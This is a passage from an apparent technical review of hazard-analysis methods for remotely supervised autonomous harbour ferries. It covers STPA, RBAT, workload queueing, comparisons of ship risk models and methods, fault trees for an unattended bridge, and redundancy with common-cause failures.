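| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | A supervisor who is steering by hand lets go before the ferry is clear of the pier |

Each entry in the table must state the circumstances that make the command dangerous, because designers would never include a command that was always dangerous. These must be the actual circumstances, not somebody's beliefs about them. "When there is a kayak ahead" belongs in the table, whereas "when the supervisor thinks the water is clear" is a possible cause and belongs in the next step. The team keeps an entry even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail.

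Each entry then becomes a requirement. For example, a supervisor must not order a ferry to hold position in the channel while another vessel is approaching. A designer could respond by adding a warning that appears on the "hold" button whenever a ferry is in the channel.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as "provably complete", but this doesn't guarantee that a team will identify every circumstance within them. A team that never thinks of kayaks can still miss the example in the top row.

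### How commands go wrong

In the fourth step, the team works backwards from each unsafe command to its causes. A controller may break down, follow unsuitable rules, receive a bad order from another controller, or work from an incorrect model of the situation. The team also looks for safe commands that never take effect. Many of the resulting scenarios involve no broken parts.

Two orders that are each safe alone can be dangerous together. Suppose Supervisor A tells ferry six to turn left around a yacht, while Supervisor B, who is watching the same yacht, tells it to stop. If the computer always follows the latest order, the ferry may begin its turn and then stop in front of the yacht. The designers could prevent this by having the computer accept orders from only one supervisor at a time, but they would then need a rule for emergencies.

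A handover can come too late even when everyone works at the expected speed. Suppose a ferry travelling at 3 metres per second detects a stationary boat 300 metres ahead, and spends 60 seconds trying to identify it before asking for help. The ferry then has 120 metres, or 40 seconds, left. The message takes 2 seconds, the supervisor needs 25 seconds to understand the situation and respond, and the ferry needs 20 seconds to turn clear. That totals 47 seconds, 7 too many. If the ferry halved its speed when it asked for help, it would have 80 seconds instead of 40.

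Old status data can mislead even a supervisor who is paying full attention. If the position on the screen is 10 seconds old, a ferry at full speed is 30 metres ahead of where it appears to be. A frozen display is worse, because the last good values may stay on the screen and look normal. The team could require the display to show the age of the data and to remove the ferry's position when the data passes a set age.

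When a link fails, the supervisor may not know whether the last command arrived. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in which a controller assumes an earlier command worked, particularly without feedback to confirm it. The ferry should therefore acknowledge each command and have a planned response to losing contact. Holding position may be sensible in a quiet part of the harbour but dangerous in the shipping channel. If a supervisor was steering by hand when the link failed, the ferry also needs a rule for what to do with the last steering command, since keeping the rudder hard over would send it in circles.

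Control can also be lost in a handover from a person to a machine. Supervisor A presses "return steering" and turns to another ferry. The navigation computer does not accept control because its sensors give conflicting readings, so it still records A as steering. Each controller's process model shows the other in charge, so neither is steering. A suitable requirement is that the controller giving up control keeps it until the other has accepted it.

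The quality of these scenarios depends heavily on who writes them. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for this step. Thomas reports that it is more rigorous and repeatable and often catches previously unknown flaws, but that its extra rules take longer to teach.

### Published STPA models of ships

*A systemic hazard analysis and management process for the concept design phase* (Valdez Banda, Kannos and colleagues, 2019) applies a version of STPA to two proposed services using small autonomous ferries in Turku, Finland. One would carry passengers about 100 metres across the Aura River, and the other would travel about 8 kilometres from the city to an island. Two experts prepared the initial analysis, and other specialists helped complete it in four workshops. They defined 10 types of accident and 15 hazards, and produced 73 safety controls, ranging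 from duplicate sensors to no-smoking signs.

Valdez Banda and colleagues did the analysis before the ferries were designed, when changes are cheapest. They also made at least one organisation responsible for each safety task. For duplicate sensors, the vessel's manufacturer was mainly responsible, and installers, maintenance companies and auditors shared the responsibility.

However, none of the 15 hazards concerns a remote supervisor, a handover or a lost link. The list includes "object detection sensor error" and "AI software failure", which Leveson and Thomas would classify as causes. People ashore appear mainly among the solutions, such as a monitoring centre that watches a ferry's stability and gives passengers spoken instructions. The specialists did consider how each safety control might be missing, wrong or badly timed. But a team that starts from a list of equipment faults and bad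 weather can follow much of STPA and still pay little attention to who commands the vessel.

The answer also changes with the number of people aboard. The Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships has defined six types of autonomous ship, two with people always on the bridge and four with the bridge unmanned all or part of the time. In *Comparison of Hazardous Scenarios for Different Ship Autonomy Types*, Kim, Haugen and colleagues (2019) used STPA to analyse each type separately, because they expected different staffing to produce different hazardous scenarios.

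An analysis of one ship would not be enough for another that is crewed differently, even if their radios were identical, because losing the link to shore would have different effects. If there is always a crew on the bridge, they lose advice from the shore but can carry on. If the bridge is unmanned at night, someone may have to wake up and take over in a situation they have not been following. If nobody is aboard, the ship must reach a safe state by itself.

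### Adding probabilities

STPA does not produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas designed it to examine the worst case without arguing about how likely that case is. This avoids invented numbers, but if the ferry company can afford either a third supervisor or a third communication link, a list of scenarios will not show which would prevent more accidents. Whether STPA finds more hazards than older methods is a separate question that only side-by-side comparisons can settle.

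One alternative is to study the tasks of people and machines together. In *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships*, Ramos, Utne and Mosleh analysed what operators ashore must do to prevent a collision, which they said researchers had rarely studied. With Thieme, they then developed a broader method in *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2019). Analysts first draw an event sequence diagram, which shows the main events in a scenario and every person and machine involved. They then break down each participant's tasks in parallel and mark where one task depends on another.

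For the ferries, a simple sequence would have six tasks. The ferry detects a boat and sends an alert with a picture. The supervisor notices the alert, judges the picture and sends an order, which the ferry carries out. If the picture never arrives, the supervisor cannot judge it, so the order fails too. In *Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis*, Thieme (2020) applies this approach to an autonomous remotely operated vehicle and calls it "success-oriented" because it models what has to go right.

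Analysts can also assign a probability to each task in the sequence. If each of the six tasks succeeded 99% of the time and the failures were independent, the whole sequence would succeed about 94% of the time (0.99⁶). It is hard to find a believable figure for a task such as "notice the alert", especially when the supervisor is busy.

A Bayesian network can include the effect of circumstances like that. It is a diagram of linked conditions, with probabilities that show how each condition affects the next. Researchers commonly use such networks to estimate collision risk for autonomous ships. Suppose that the harbour has fog 10% of the time, and that fog affects both the camera and the supervisors:

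| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses a boat | 1% | 10% |
| Supervisor responds too late | 2% | 30% |

Averaged over all weather, the camera misses 1.9% of boats and the supervisor is late 4.8% of the time. These failures tend to happen together in fog, so both occur in (0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02) + (0.1 × 0.10 × 0.30), or about 0.32%, of encounters. That is three and a half times the 0.09% an analyst would get by treating the failures as independent and multiplying the two averages. An ordinary fault tree could give the lower answer if the analyst forgot that the two branches share a cause.

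The network's results are only as reliable as the figures entered into it. Few autonomous ferries are in service, so many of those figures would have to come from expert judgement, and a precise result could hide how uncertain they were.

### The European Risk-Based Assessment Tool

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) and DNV, by contrast, gave up estimating the probability of software failures. EMSA had commissioned DNV to develop a Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) for autonomous ships, partly because, as EMSA explains, national authorities might otherwise interpret safety differently. EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021) explains that software can fail because of overlooked dependencies, poor requirements or unexpected inputs, and that there are too many possibilities for anyone to assign a likelihood with confidence. The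 European Commission put the tool forward to the IMO in its *Union submission to the 107th session* (2023).

*RBAT Method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure in 19 steps. Analysts list the ship's functions and record which person or computer performs each one. They then apply guide words that closely resemble STPA's four categories, plus additions such as "not followed/rejected", which covers working equipment that rejects or ignores a command.

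The tool rates each scenario on three factors. Exposure is how often the ship meets conditions in which the problem could cause an accident, such as nearby traffic. Severity is how bad the worst outcome would be. The third factor is how effectively measures could prevent the accident once the problem has started. The tool normally rates built-in fault detection no higher than "moderate". One effective independent measure raises the rating to "medium", two raise it to "high", and the scale continues up to four measures.

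Severity depends on who is nearby. In one example from Kvinnesland and colleagues, a ship is limited to 5 knots in a harbour. They expect a collision with another ship at that speed to cause injuries but no deaths. A collision with a small boat could still kill several people, so the speed limit does not reduce that collision's severity rating.

The rules on human supervision are the most useful part for command and control. Kvinnesland and colleagues distinguish active supervision, in which a person continuously watches a function, from passive supervision, in which the person is available to respond to an alarm. They also allow one person to take part in several safety measures, but analysts cannot credit more measures than there are independent ways to detect the problem. For example, two emergency buttons count as one measure if the supervisor relies on the same alarm to know when to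 press either of them.

Suppose a ferry's software mistakes a kayak for driftwood. The built-in fault detection finds nothing, because nothing has broken. A radar alarm may not help, since Kvinnesland and colleagues note that kayaks may not appear on radar. A supervisor actively watching the camera pictures could count as one independent measure, for a rating of "medium". Under passive supervision, no alarm sounds and nobody looks, so the rating is "moderate" at best.

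This matters because one of EMSA's test cases closely resembles the harbour ferries. In it, ten small passenger ferries with no crew operate in sheltered but busy waters. A remote operator supervises them passively during a normal crossing, but actively if a fire forces passengers to evacuate.

With this tool, analysts either accept or reject a safety measure, so a supervisor who would notice 99% of kayaks could receive the same credit as one who would notice 80%. The tool is good at exposing safeguards that depend on each other, but much less useful for comparing safeguards of the same type. It also leaves open who watches the other nine test ferries while the operator deals with the fire. Kvinnesland and colleagues include a later step for testing the effects of supervision when two vessels enter demanding phases at once.

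### Can two supervisors handle ten ferries?

A basic workload calculation needs only three numbers:

Load = number of ferries × requests per ferry per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

Suppose each of the ten ferries sends two requests an hour and a supervisor needs three minutes to handle each request. The load is 10 × 2 × 3 ÷ 60 = 1.0, so the requests would occupy one supervisor full time. With two supervisors on duty, each would be busy half the time.

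Suppose fog raises the rate to six requests per ferry per hour. The load rises to 3.0, with only two supervisors to handle it. Sixty requests arrive each hour and the supervisors can answer 40, so the queue grows by 20 an hour without limit. A request that arrived after one hour would wait about 30 minutes. In practice, the waiting ferries might stop and send no new requests, which would leave the harbour full of stationary ferries.

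Even in clear weather, when each supervisor is busy 50% of the time on average, both are sometimes busy at once. If requests arrive at random and their lengths vary around the three-minute average, queueing theory gives the chance of this as load² ÷ (2 + load), which is one in three for a load of 1.0.

| Requests per ferry per hour | Load | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, over all requests | Requests that wait over 100 seconds |
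|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 33% | 1 minute | 19% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 64% | 3.9 minutes | 49% |
| 6 | 3.0 | Almost all | Keeps growing | Almost all |

A ferry at full speed has only those 100 seconds before it reaches a boat 300 metres ahead, so nearly one in five answers to urgent requests about such a boat would come too late, even on a clear day. Answering urgent requests first would help, but both supervisors might still be busy with tasks they could not safely leave.

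To keep each supervisor busy no more than half the time in fog, the company could run only three ferries with its present two supervisors, or run all ten with six. It could also redesign the ferries to ask for help less often. The three-minute figure is an assumption, and the company would need experiments with real supervisors to replace it. The calculation also leaves out the time supervisors spend watching ferries that have not asked for help, so active supervision would allow fewer ferries per person.

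### What an assessment must establish

A command and control assessment should cover six subjects. The ferry company would need to repeat it for normal crossings, manual docking and emergencies, because the person in charge and the time available differ between them.

| Subject | What the assessor must establish | Possible evidence for the ferries |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may command each vessel at each moment, whose order takes priority, and how control changes hands | Handover trials in which the receiving controller refuses or does not respond |
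| Link | Whether commands and status reports arrive intact and on time wherever the vessel operates | Measurements along every route, including behind large ships and in storms |
| Feedback | Whether each controller has the information needed to choose a safe command, and can tell when it is out of date | Tests with frozen pictures, delayed positions and missing confirmations |
| Time to act | Whether detection, communication, understanding and manoeuvring fit into the time before harm | Timed trials at full speed with the slowest acceptable link |
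| Workload | How many vessels each person can handle when several need help at once | Request rates in fog and heavy traffic, and a limit on ferries per supervisor |
| Behaviour when command is lost | What the vessel does without instructions, whether that is safe in its current location, and who recovers it | Link-loss trials in the channel, at the dock and during manual steering |

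## Reviews and comparisons of hazard analysis methods

Published risk models for ships often leave these subjects out. *Assessing Ship Risk Model Applicability to Marine Autonomous Surface Ships* (Thieme, Utne and Haugen, 2018) examined 64 models from 2005 onwards to see whether any would suit autonomous ships. The models estimate how likely a ship is to collide with another ship, hit a fixed structure such as an oil platform, or run aground. Ten of them met six or more of the study's nine criteria, but none was suitable for direct use.

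A model is narrower than a method. Fault tree analysis is a method, whereas one analyst's fault tree for supply ships approaching a particular platform is a model. If that tree does not include a link to the shore, another analyst may be able to add one without changing the method. A low score for a model is therefore only weak evidence against the method used to build it.

### Nine criteria for a ship risk model

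Thieme and colleagues started with the jobs a crew does on a conventional ship, such as keeping a lookout and repairing machinery. They worked out what a ship would need if some or all of the crew were absent, and turned those needs into criteria.

| What the model should include | Models that fully do so (of 64) |
|---|---|
| Performance of software and control algorithms | 21 |
| Screens and controls, and how well people can use them | 13 |
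| Communication between the ship and a shore base | 6 |
| Communication between operators | 12 |
| Maintenance and reliability | 24 |
| Functional redundancy | 6 |
| Different operating modes and changes in the level of autonomy | 14 |
| Communication between operators and other vessels | 21 |
| Different crew levels | 10 |

Only three of the criteria (software, maintenance and redundancy) are purely about equipment. The other six concern how people communicate with the ship or supervise it. Redundancy and the link to the shore had the lowest counts, with only six models covering each. In their conclusion, Thieme and colleagues judge the shore link more strictly and credit only two models with covering it, both for uncrewed ships.

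Thieme and colleagues scored the models fairly generously. They gave credit for software to models that included a failure of navigation aids, though they admit this is not a very detailed analysis. Most of the models credited for operating modes got that credit for including a pilot or other outside help. Even so, 24 of the 64 models met none of the criteria, even partly.

Many of the low-scoring models describe a stretch of water instead of a ship. They usually multiply two probabilities:

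P = Pₐ × P꜀

Analysts use traffic data to estimate Pₐ, the probability that two vessels meet on a collision course. P꜀, the causation probability, is the probability that nobody then takes avoiding action. Suppose a ferry is on a collision course with another vessel 500 times a year, and avoidance fails once in 10,000 encounters. The model predicts 0.05 collisions a year, or one every 20 years.

If the ferry company removed the crew but kept the same route, the 500 encounters might still be about right. But the "one in 10,000" comes from ships with people on the bridge. It combines the effects of the crew, the equipment and the ship's ability to manoeuvre in a single number, so the effects of almost everything that autonomy changes can't be seen separately. Because there are too few autonomous ships to supply accident records, Thieme and colleagues recommend expert assessments and test data.

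Some models for crewed ships have parts worth reusing. Hassel's 2017 model of ships passing offshore platforms covers communication with the shore, between operators and with other vessels. Trucco and colleagues' 2008 model uses a Bayesian network to adjust the probabilities in a fault tree. For the harbour ferries, such a network could raise the probability of a missed alert when a supervisor is tired or has too many ferries to watch.

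Three of the ten highest-scoring models were designed for uncrewed ships. Jensen drew up one of them in 2015, a set of fault and event trees for a bulk carrier. (An event tree starts with an event, such as a loss of power, and branches according to whether each later safeguard works.) Wróbel and colleagues produced the other two, a Bayesian network and an STPA analysis. Jensen's trees and the STPA analysis received identical scores on all nine criteria. By this measure, whether the method was old or new mattered less than whether the model was designed for an uncrewed ship.

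None of the three models covers communication between operators, so they would miss the case in which each ferry supervisor thinks the other has taken over. Thieme and colleagues also found all three rather superficial, since there was no settled ship design to analyse. They still saw a need for dedicated methods such as STPA to assess software and control systems, because methods with equal coverage scores can differ in depth.

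### Do the criteria favour some methods?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards applicability evaluation of hazard analysis methods for autonomous ships*, reviewed 29 methods using studies from nearly 50 years. They assessed the methods against their own criteria, which they based on the characteristics of autonomous ships. STPA met every criterion, but they concluded that methods based on chains of failures could not ensure adequate protection for these ships.

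This result depends heavily on the choice of criteria, and reasonable criteria differ from one decision to another. If the ferry company wants a method that covers software, human decisions and unsafe interactions between working parts, STPA would do very well and a basic fault tree would do badly. If the company instead wants a method that gives probabilities, ranks the hazards and needs little training, STPA would come near the bottom.

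Zhou and colleagues derived their requirements from systems engineering, which has much in common with the thinking behind STPA. They also consider hazard analysis more suitable than probability-based risk assessment while a ship is in development, so they are unlikely to penalise a method for producing no probabilities. A regulator might penalise it, because the IMO's Formal Safety Assessment includes identifying hazards, then assessing risks and comparing the costs and benefits of safety measures.

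Favouring STPA does not by itself make the criteria wrong, since a method that does not cover software is a poor choice for a ship steered by software. A perfect score shows only that a method can address each subject, and a team using it could still overlook an important hazard. Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest research into combining STPA with other methods.

*Risk Analysis of Autonomous Ships*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, takes STPA as its starting point and looks for methods that could fill its gaps. The assessment covered 35 candidates related to software, security, people in the control loop and emerging risks. It selected seven:

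| Purpose | Methods selected |
|---|---|
| Software | 1 |
| Security | 1 |
| Emerging risks | 1 |
| Human factors | 2 |
| General methods based on Bayesian networks | 2 |

Almost all the applicable methods provided information that STPA alone did not. This does not contradict the perfect score that Zhou and colleagues gave STPA. For example, an STPA diagram can meet a criterion about human control by including a supervisor. A specialist human factors method may reveal much more about why that supervisor would miss an alert.

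Analysts who add methods get results that differ greatly and are hard to combine into one estimate of risk. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* (2023) proposes addressing this by using both STPA and the older FMEA to build a Bayesian network for software risk on autonomous ships.

### Trials of two methods on the same system

Reviewers can score methods against criteria without finding any hazards. A more direct test is to have two teams analyze the same system, each with a different method.

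*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) compares STPA with HAZOP for a fleet of driverless vehicles that carry containers around a port. A central computer sends each vehicle its route in stages. The vehicles share the roads with trucks, manually driven machines, cyclists and pedestrians, so the designers cannot rely on a fence to keep people away.

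Three researchers carried out the STPA and two carried out the HAZOP. All had several years of experience with traditional methods, but only one member of the STPA team had used STPA before. The teams agreed on a description of the system, worked at a similar level of detail, and took about the same amount of time.

HAZOP and STPA led to mostly similar scenarios. Both worked well for commands that arrive late or in the wrong order, which Heikkilä and colleagues attribute to the similarity between HAZOP's guide words and STPA's categories. A HAZOP team can also add guide words, which might have helped with hazards specific to autonomy, but this team did not identify any it needed.

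HAZOP is used to find deviations from the intended design, so it offers little help when the design itself is unsafe. STPA led the teams to pay more attention to the surrounding conditions and to whether a vehicle had carried out a command.

STPA was harder to learn and produced long written results that did not give a quick overview of the main problems. The amount of text sometimes hindered group work. However, its set format made the findings easier for an outsider to follow. The control diagram also helped reveal gaps in the design, although the team found it very difficult to draw without a detailed description of the system.

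Leveson and Thomas claim in their handbook that, in every comparison, STPA has found everything the older methods found, along with many additional causes, and has used fewer resources. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that the handbook gives no direct references for this claim. In their own trial, the two methods produced similar scenarios and took a similar amount of time, which does not support the claim. The trial was not decisive, though, because the STPA team had less practice with its method and the two teams exchanged some ideas at the start, which may have made their results more alike.

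Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, carried out an FMEA of a car's forward collision avoidance system and compared it with a 2014 STPA of the same system. The system detects obstacles with radar, a camera and other sensors, warns the driver if a collision seems likely, and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. The two analyses produced similar results.

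Sulaman and colleagues used a broader version of FMEA than the one STPA's supporters often criticise for considering only broken parts. Their version covered software as well as hardware. They identified the function of each component and considered software defects, errors at the interfaces between components, timing problems and security breaches. For example, faulty pressure software might make the car brake when it should not. Extending FMEA in this way can remove much of the difference between the two methods.

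The trial provides less evidence about command and control because a driver was still in the car and the designers did not have to plan for a remote supervisor or a lost link. Sulaman and colleagues also note that FMEA covers only one cause at a time. An FMEA of the ferries could therefore miss the combined effect of fog on the cameras and the supervisors.

*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis for systems made up of several interacting, software-heavy parts. In functional hazard analysis, engineers list a system's functions and consider what happens if each one fails. Aircraft engineers use it at the start of ARP 4761, the aviation industry's safety assessment process. The comparison concerned writing safety requirements, which is one of STPA's strengths because each unsafe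 command leads directly to a requirement. It does not show that STPA is also better for estimating risk or choosing between two designs.

### Results that depend on the analyst

When a comparison uses only one team per method, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the method or the people. A HAZOP team with a former harbour pilot might think of a drifting barge that an STPA team missed, but the pilot would probably have thought of it using STPA too.

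STPA has clear rules for writing down unsafe commands, but teams rely more on their own judgement to explain how those commands could occur. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Applied to the Operation of Fully Autonomous Vessels* describes this stage as brainstorming by an experienced group and accepts that the group will miss some cases. An analyst working alone has less time and experience and is likely to miss more. The paper proposes borrowing categories such as communication, human factors, digital equipment and mechanical parts from older methods and working through them in turn.

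Heikkilä and colleagues also think checklists for each industry would help, as long as they do not narrow the team's thinking. HAZOP has a similar weakness, since its success depends strongly on who leads the meetings. Thomas's more formal procedure should reduce the variation between STPA teams.

A fairer trial would use several teams for each method, such as three applying HAZOP to the ferries and three applying STPA. If the HAZOP teams' results differ from one another as much as they differ from the STPA teams' results, the company should worry more about choosing the right people than the right method.

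### Why a longer list of hazards may not be better

Analysts divide hazards differently. One team might write a single entry for "stop command arrives late", while another writes three, for a late command near the dock, in the shipping channel and beside a swimmer. The longer list may not contain any new hazards, and its extra detail is useful only if the three situations need different safeguards.

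A count also gives the same weight to trivial and serious hazards, so a method can score well by listing ten minor hazards, such as scratched paint, while missing the hazard of two supervisors giving conflicting orders. FMEA deals with this by giving each failure a risk priority number. In the version that Sulaman and colleagues used, analysts rate severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiply the three ratings, for a maximum of 125. These ratings can also mislead, because their published scale gives a higher detectability score to a fault that existing checks would probably catch. Easily detected faults therefore move up the list, whereas engineers normally give priority to faults that are hard to detect.

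The overlap between two teams' hazard lists is more informative than the length of the lists, because it can be used to estimate how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 40 distinct hazards and another finds 50, with 30 on both lists, for a combined total of 60. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and the same calculation gives 40 × 50 ÷ 30, or about 67 hazards, so about seven would be missing from both lists. The true number is probably higher, because a hazard that is difficult for one team to imagine is often difficult for the other.

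Sulaman and colleagues left out the FMEA step in which engineers choose countermeasures, so their trial compares the problems the methods found, not the safety of the resulting designs. A stronger test would record each team's predictions before a ferry fleet entered service and compare them with the incidents that followed. That would take years, and the comparison would have to account for hazards that were prevented because a team had found them.

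### Fault trees for an unattended bridge

B ZERO, a project funded by the German government, aims to let a cargo ship navigate on the open sea for up to eight hours with nobody on the bridge. The crew remains on board and can take over. *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge* (Yildiz, Constapel et al., 2023) uses conventional methods to compare this with the usual arrangement, in which an officer is always on watch.

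The team identified 27 hazardous conditions and drew 63 fault trees to estimate their probabilities. It then put the results into event trees that ended in either a collision or foundering, in which the ship sinks in bad weather. Much of the structure and data came from the trees that Jensen had drawn for an uncrewed bulk carrier. The estimates, as chances in a million, were as follows:

| Starting event | Outcome | Conventional bridge | Unattended bridge |
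|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | Collision | 0.117 | 0.344 |
| Machinery failure | Collision | 1.11 | 0.370 |
| Blackout | Foundering | 3,160 | 379 |
| Machinery failure | Foundering | 4,790 | 378 |

When the two starting events are combined, the unattended bridge reduces the estimated probability of a collision by about 40% and of foundering by about 90%. But after a blackout, it makes a collision nearly three times as likely. Yildiz and colleagues explain that the autonomous system loses power too, so the crew get no timely warning of a ship on a collision course. The trees therefore did reveal a serious command and control problem.

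They also found that, among the autonomous system's own components, a failed takeover by the crew had the greatest influence on the probability of a collision. It was the most likely of the top ten failures, at 4.79%. Analysts can find this kind of weakness with fault trees if they include the handover to the crew as an event.

The lower overall risk comes mainly from counting the crew as an extra barrier. On a conventional bridge, a mistake by the crew may be enough to cause an accident. With B ZERO, the software must fail first, and the crew must then fail to correct it. A rough calculation with three of the project's figures shows the effect:

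- The collision avoidance software fails in 2.58% of cases.
- The takeover fails in 4.79% of cases.
- A person makes an error in 2.32% of cases.

If these failures are independent, the software and the crew both fail in 0.0258 × (1 − 0.9521 × 0.9768), or about 0.18%, of cases, compared with 2.32% for a person alone. However, a crew away from the bridge can step in only if an alarm calls them. If half the software failures are silent, perhaps because the system has not noticed the other ship, the combined figure rises to about 1.4%, and more than half of the improvement is lost. This calculation is much simpler than the project's 63 trees, but it shows why an assessor should find out how many failures would trigger an alarm.

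The input data are another weakness. Yildiz and colleagues estimated software failures from preliminary tests and expert opinion, and took most of the other figures from existing literature, some of it old and from other industries. For leaking fuel pipes, for example, they used a 1987 study of pipework in nuclear reactors. They intended the results as a relative comparison, which is sensible because an error that affects both bridges equally will partly cancel out. But an error in the software or takeover figures would remain in the comparison, since only the unattended bridge depends on them.

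B ZERO is good evidence that engineers can extend fault and event trees to cover a new division of work between people and software. It is weaker evidence for the harbour ferries, which have no crew on board and operate in much busier water. Their trees would also have to include the shore link and the chance that both supervisors are already helping other ferries.

### What the expert workshops concluded

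The Trondheim group wanted to keep existing models and add an assessment of command and control, but it also considered alternatives. It valued STPA because one analysis can include software, equipment, people and organisations. However, the method took a lot of work, few people in industry knew how to use it, and it did not rank the hazards. For handovers, the group wanted analysts to establish what information the person needs, how the system provides it and how much time there is. It attributed much of the difficulty with failure frequencies to software, because software's past performance is a poor guide to its future performance, especially if it keeps learning.

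Thirty specialists met in Dublin in August 2022 to discuss the safety of autonomous systems. They expected the foundations of risk assessment to differ little from those for conventional systems, according to *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023). Analysts would still identify hazards, develop scenarios, and estimate their frequency and consequences. The specialists considered current methods a good starting point, particularly with new guide words, and recommended using new methods alongside them.

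The participants had two larger doubts. They questioned whether scenario-based methods would remain practical, because an autonomous system may face more scenarios than analysts can work through, and small changes in a scenario can make artificial intelligence fail in different ways. They also thought that many methods for estimating human error were better suited to simple, repetitive tasks than to supervising an autonomous system. As a partial solution, they suggested drawing more on the nuclear industry's long experience with control rooms, while allowing for the differences.

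The participants could not say exactly when an existing method stops being good enough and a new one is needed. They wanted clear criteria that would also show companies what they would gain by switching, because a new method requires training and changes to established procedures. A ferry company can reasonably use FMEA for a steering motor and STPA for conflicting commands, but there is no agreed test for the many cases in between.

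By the 2024 workshop in Krakow, the discussion had moved towards systems already in service. Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues (2025) report in *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* that participants saw people moving into remote supervision, particularly in shipping and the nuclear industry. Several argued that existing models of human error needed to change as a result. Participants also wanted companies to monitor safety continuously, learn from near misses and test software updates rigorously.

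The workshops provide informed opinion rather than experimental evidence, and they are not independent of the reviews. Thieme and Utne, who scored the 64 ship models with Haugen, also edited the Dublin proceedings and helped write the Krakow summary. Their repeated support for extending existing methods should not count as separate findings. The Krakow participants proposed redundancy to cope with failed sensors but did not estimate how much safety it would add.

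## What redundancy adds: calculations and experiments

An engineer can estimate how much a second sensor or link improves reliability by combining the failure probabilities of the individual parts. The rules for combining them do not depend on having a crew, so they apply unchanged to an uncrewed ferry. Their results can be misleading, mainly because they assume that the parts fail independently.

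### Series and parallel systems

Parts are in series if the system needs all of them, and in parallel if any one of them is enough. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the reliabilities of the parts, and the parts fail independently, the reliability of the whole is:

Series: R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

Parallel: R = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₙ)

Suppose a ferry needs its camera, navigation computer and steering motor to complete a crossing, and each works on 99% of crossings. All three work on about 97% (0.99³). Adding a second steering motor in parallel raises steering reliability to 99.99%, but the ferry as a whole only reaches 98%, because it still depends on one camera and one computer.

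Two steering motors can share the work, but two computers may give different steering commands. One solution is to stop whenever they do. Swedish railway engineers designed signals that turned red if two separately written programs gave different results. A train can wait at a red signal, but a ferry in a shipping channel may not be able to stop. With three computers, the ferry can follow the majority, and the vote fails only if at least two computers fail. If each computer fails independently with probability p, the vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about three times in a million when p is one in 1,000.

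Extra channels can also cause more unnecessary stops. If either of two detectors can stop the ferry, and each raises a false alarm on 1% of crossings, the ferry will stop unnecessarily on almost 2%.

### Failures with a shared cause

The formulas above leave out common-cause failures, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines to include parts that fail within a specified time, not only at the same instant. The usual way to include such failures in a calculation is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of each channel's failures that also disable the other channel. For two channels that each fail with probability p:

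P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Suppose the ferry has two channels for carrying out a stop command, and each fails once in 1,000 demands:

| Arrangement | All channels fail, per million demands |
|---|---|
| Two channels, fully independent | 1 |
| Two channels, 5% of failures shared | 51 |
| Three channels, 5% of failures shared by all | 50 |
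| Two channels, 5% shared, each channel twice as reliable | 25 |
| Two channels, 2.5% shared | 26 |

When the two channels share a small fraction of their failures, the pair is about fifty times worse than it would be if they failed independently. A third channel hardly helps, because the shared failures disable it too. Halving the shared fraction, perhaps by giving each channel its own power supply, helps as much as making both channels twice as reliable.

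Engineers rarely have enough failure records to measure β, so they estimate it from a checklist in IEC 61508 about design and operation. The basic model also gives the same rate of shared failures whether a system needs one or two of its three channels to work. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes a method that corrects this with an extra factor for each voting arrangement.

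### Programs that fail together

Two computers running the same program share every mistake in it. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions from one specification, and the system follows the majority. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently.

Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working separately, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

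Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the programmers made the same mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked only one of those cases. About half of the faults involved at least two programs. Students at the two universities had no contact, yet programs from both failed on the same inputs.

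Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the experiment had used a casual programming process and too little testing. They expected a more disciplined process to remove most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA-led team tested this with 20 programs, using a development method close to the critics', and also rejected independence.

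The critics were right that the programs were small, only a few hundred lines each, but Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to this one problem and had not concluded that voting was useless. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed on about one input in a million. Voting made the system many times more reliable, but a calculation that assumed independence would have overstated the improvement about fortyfold.

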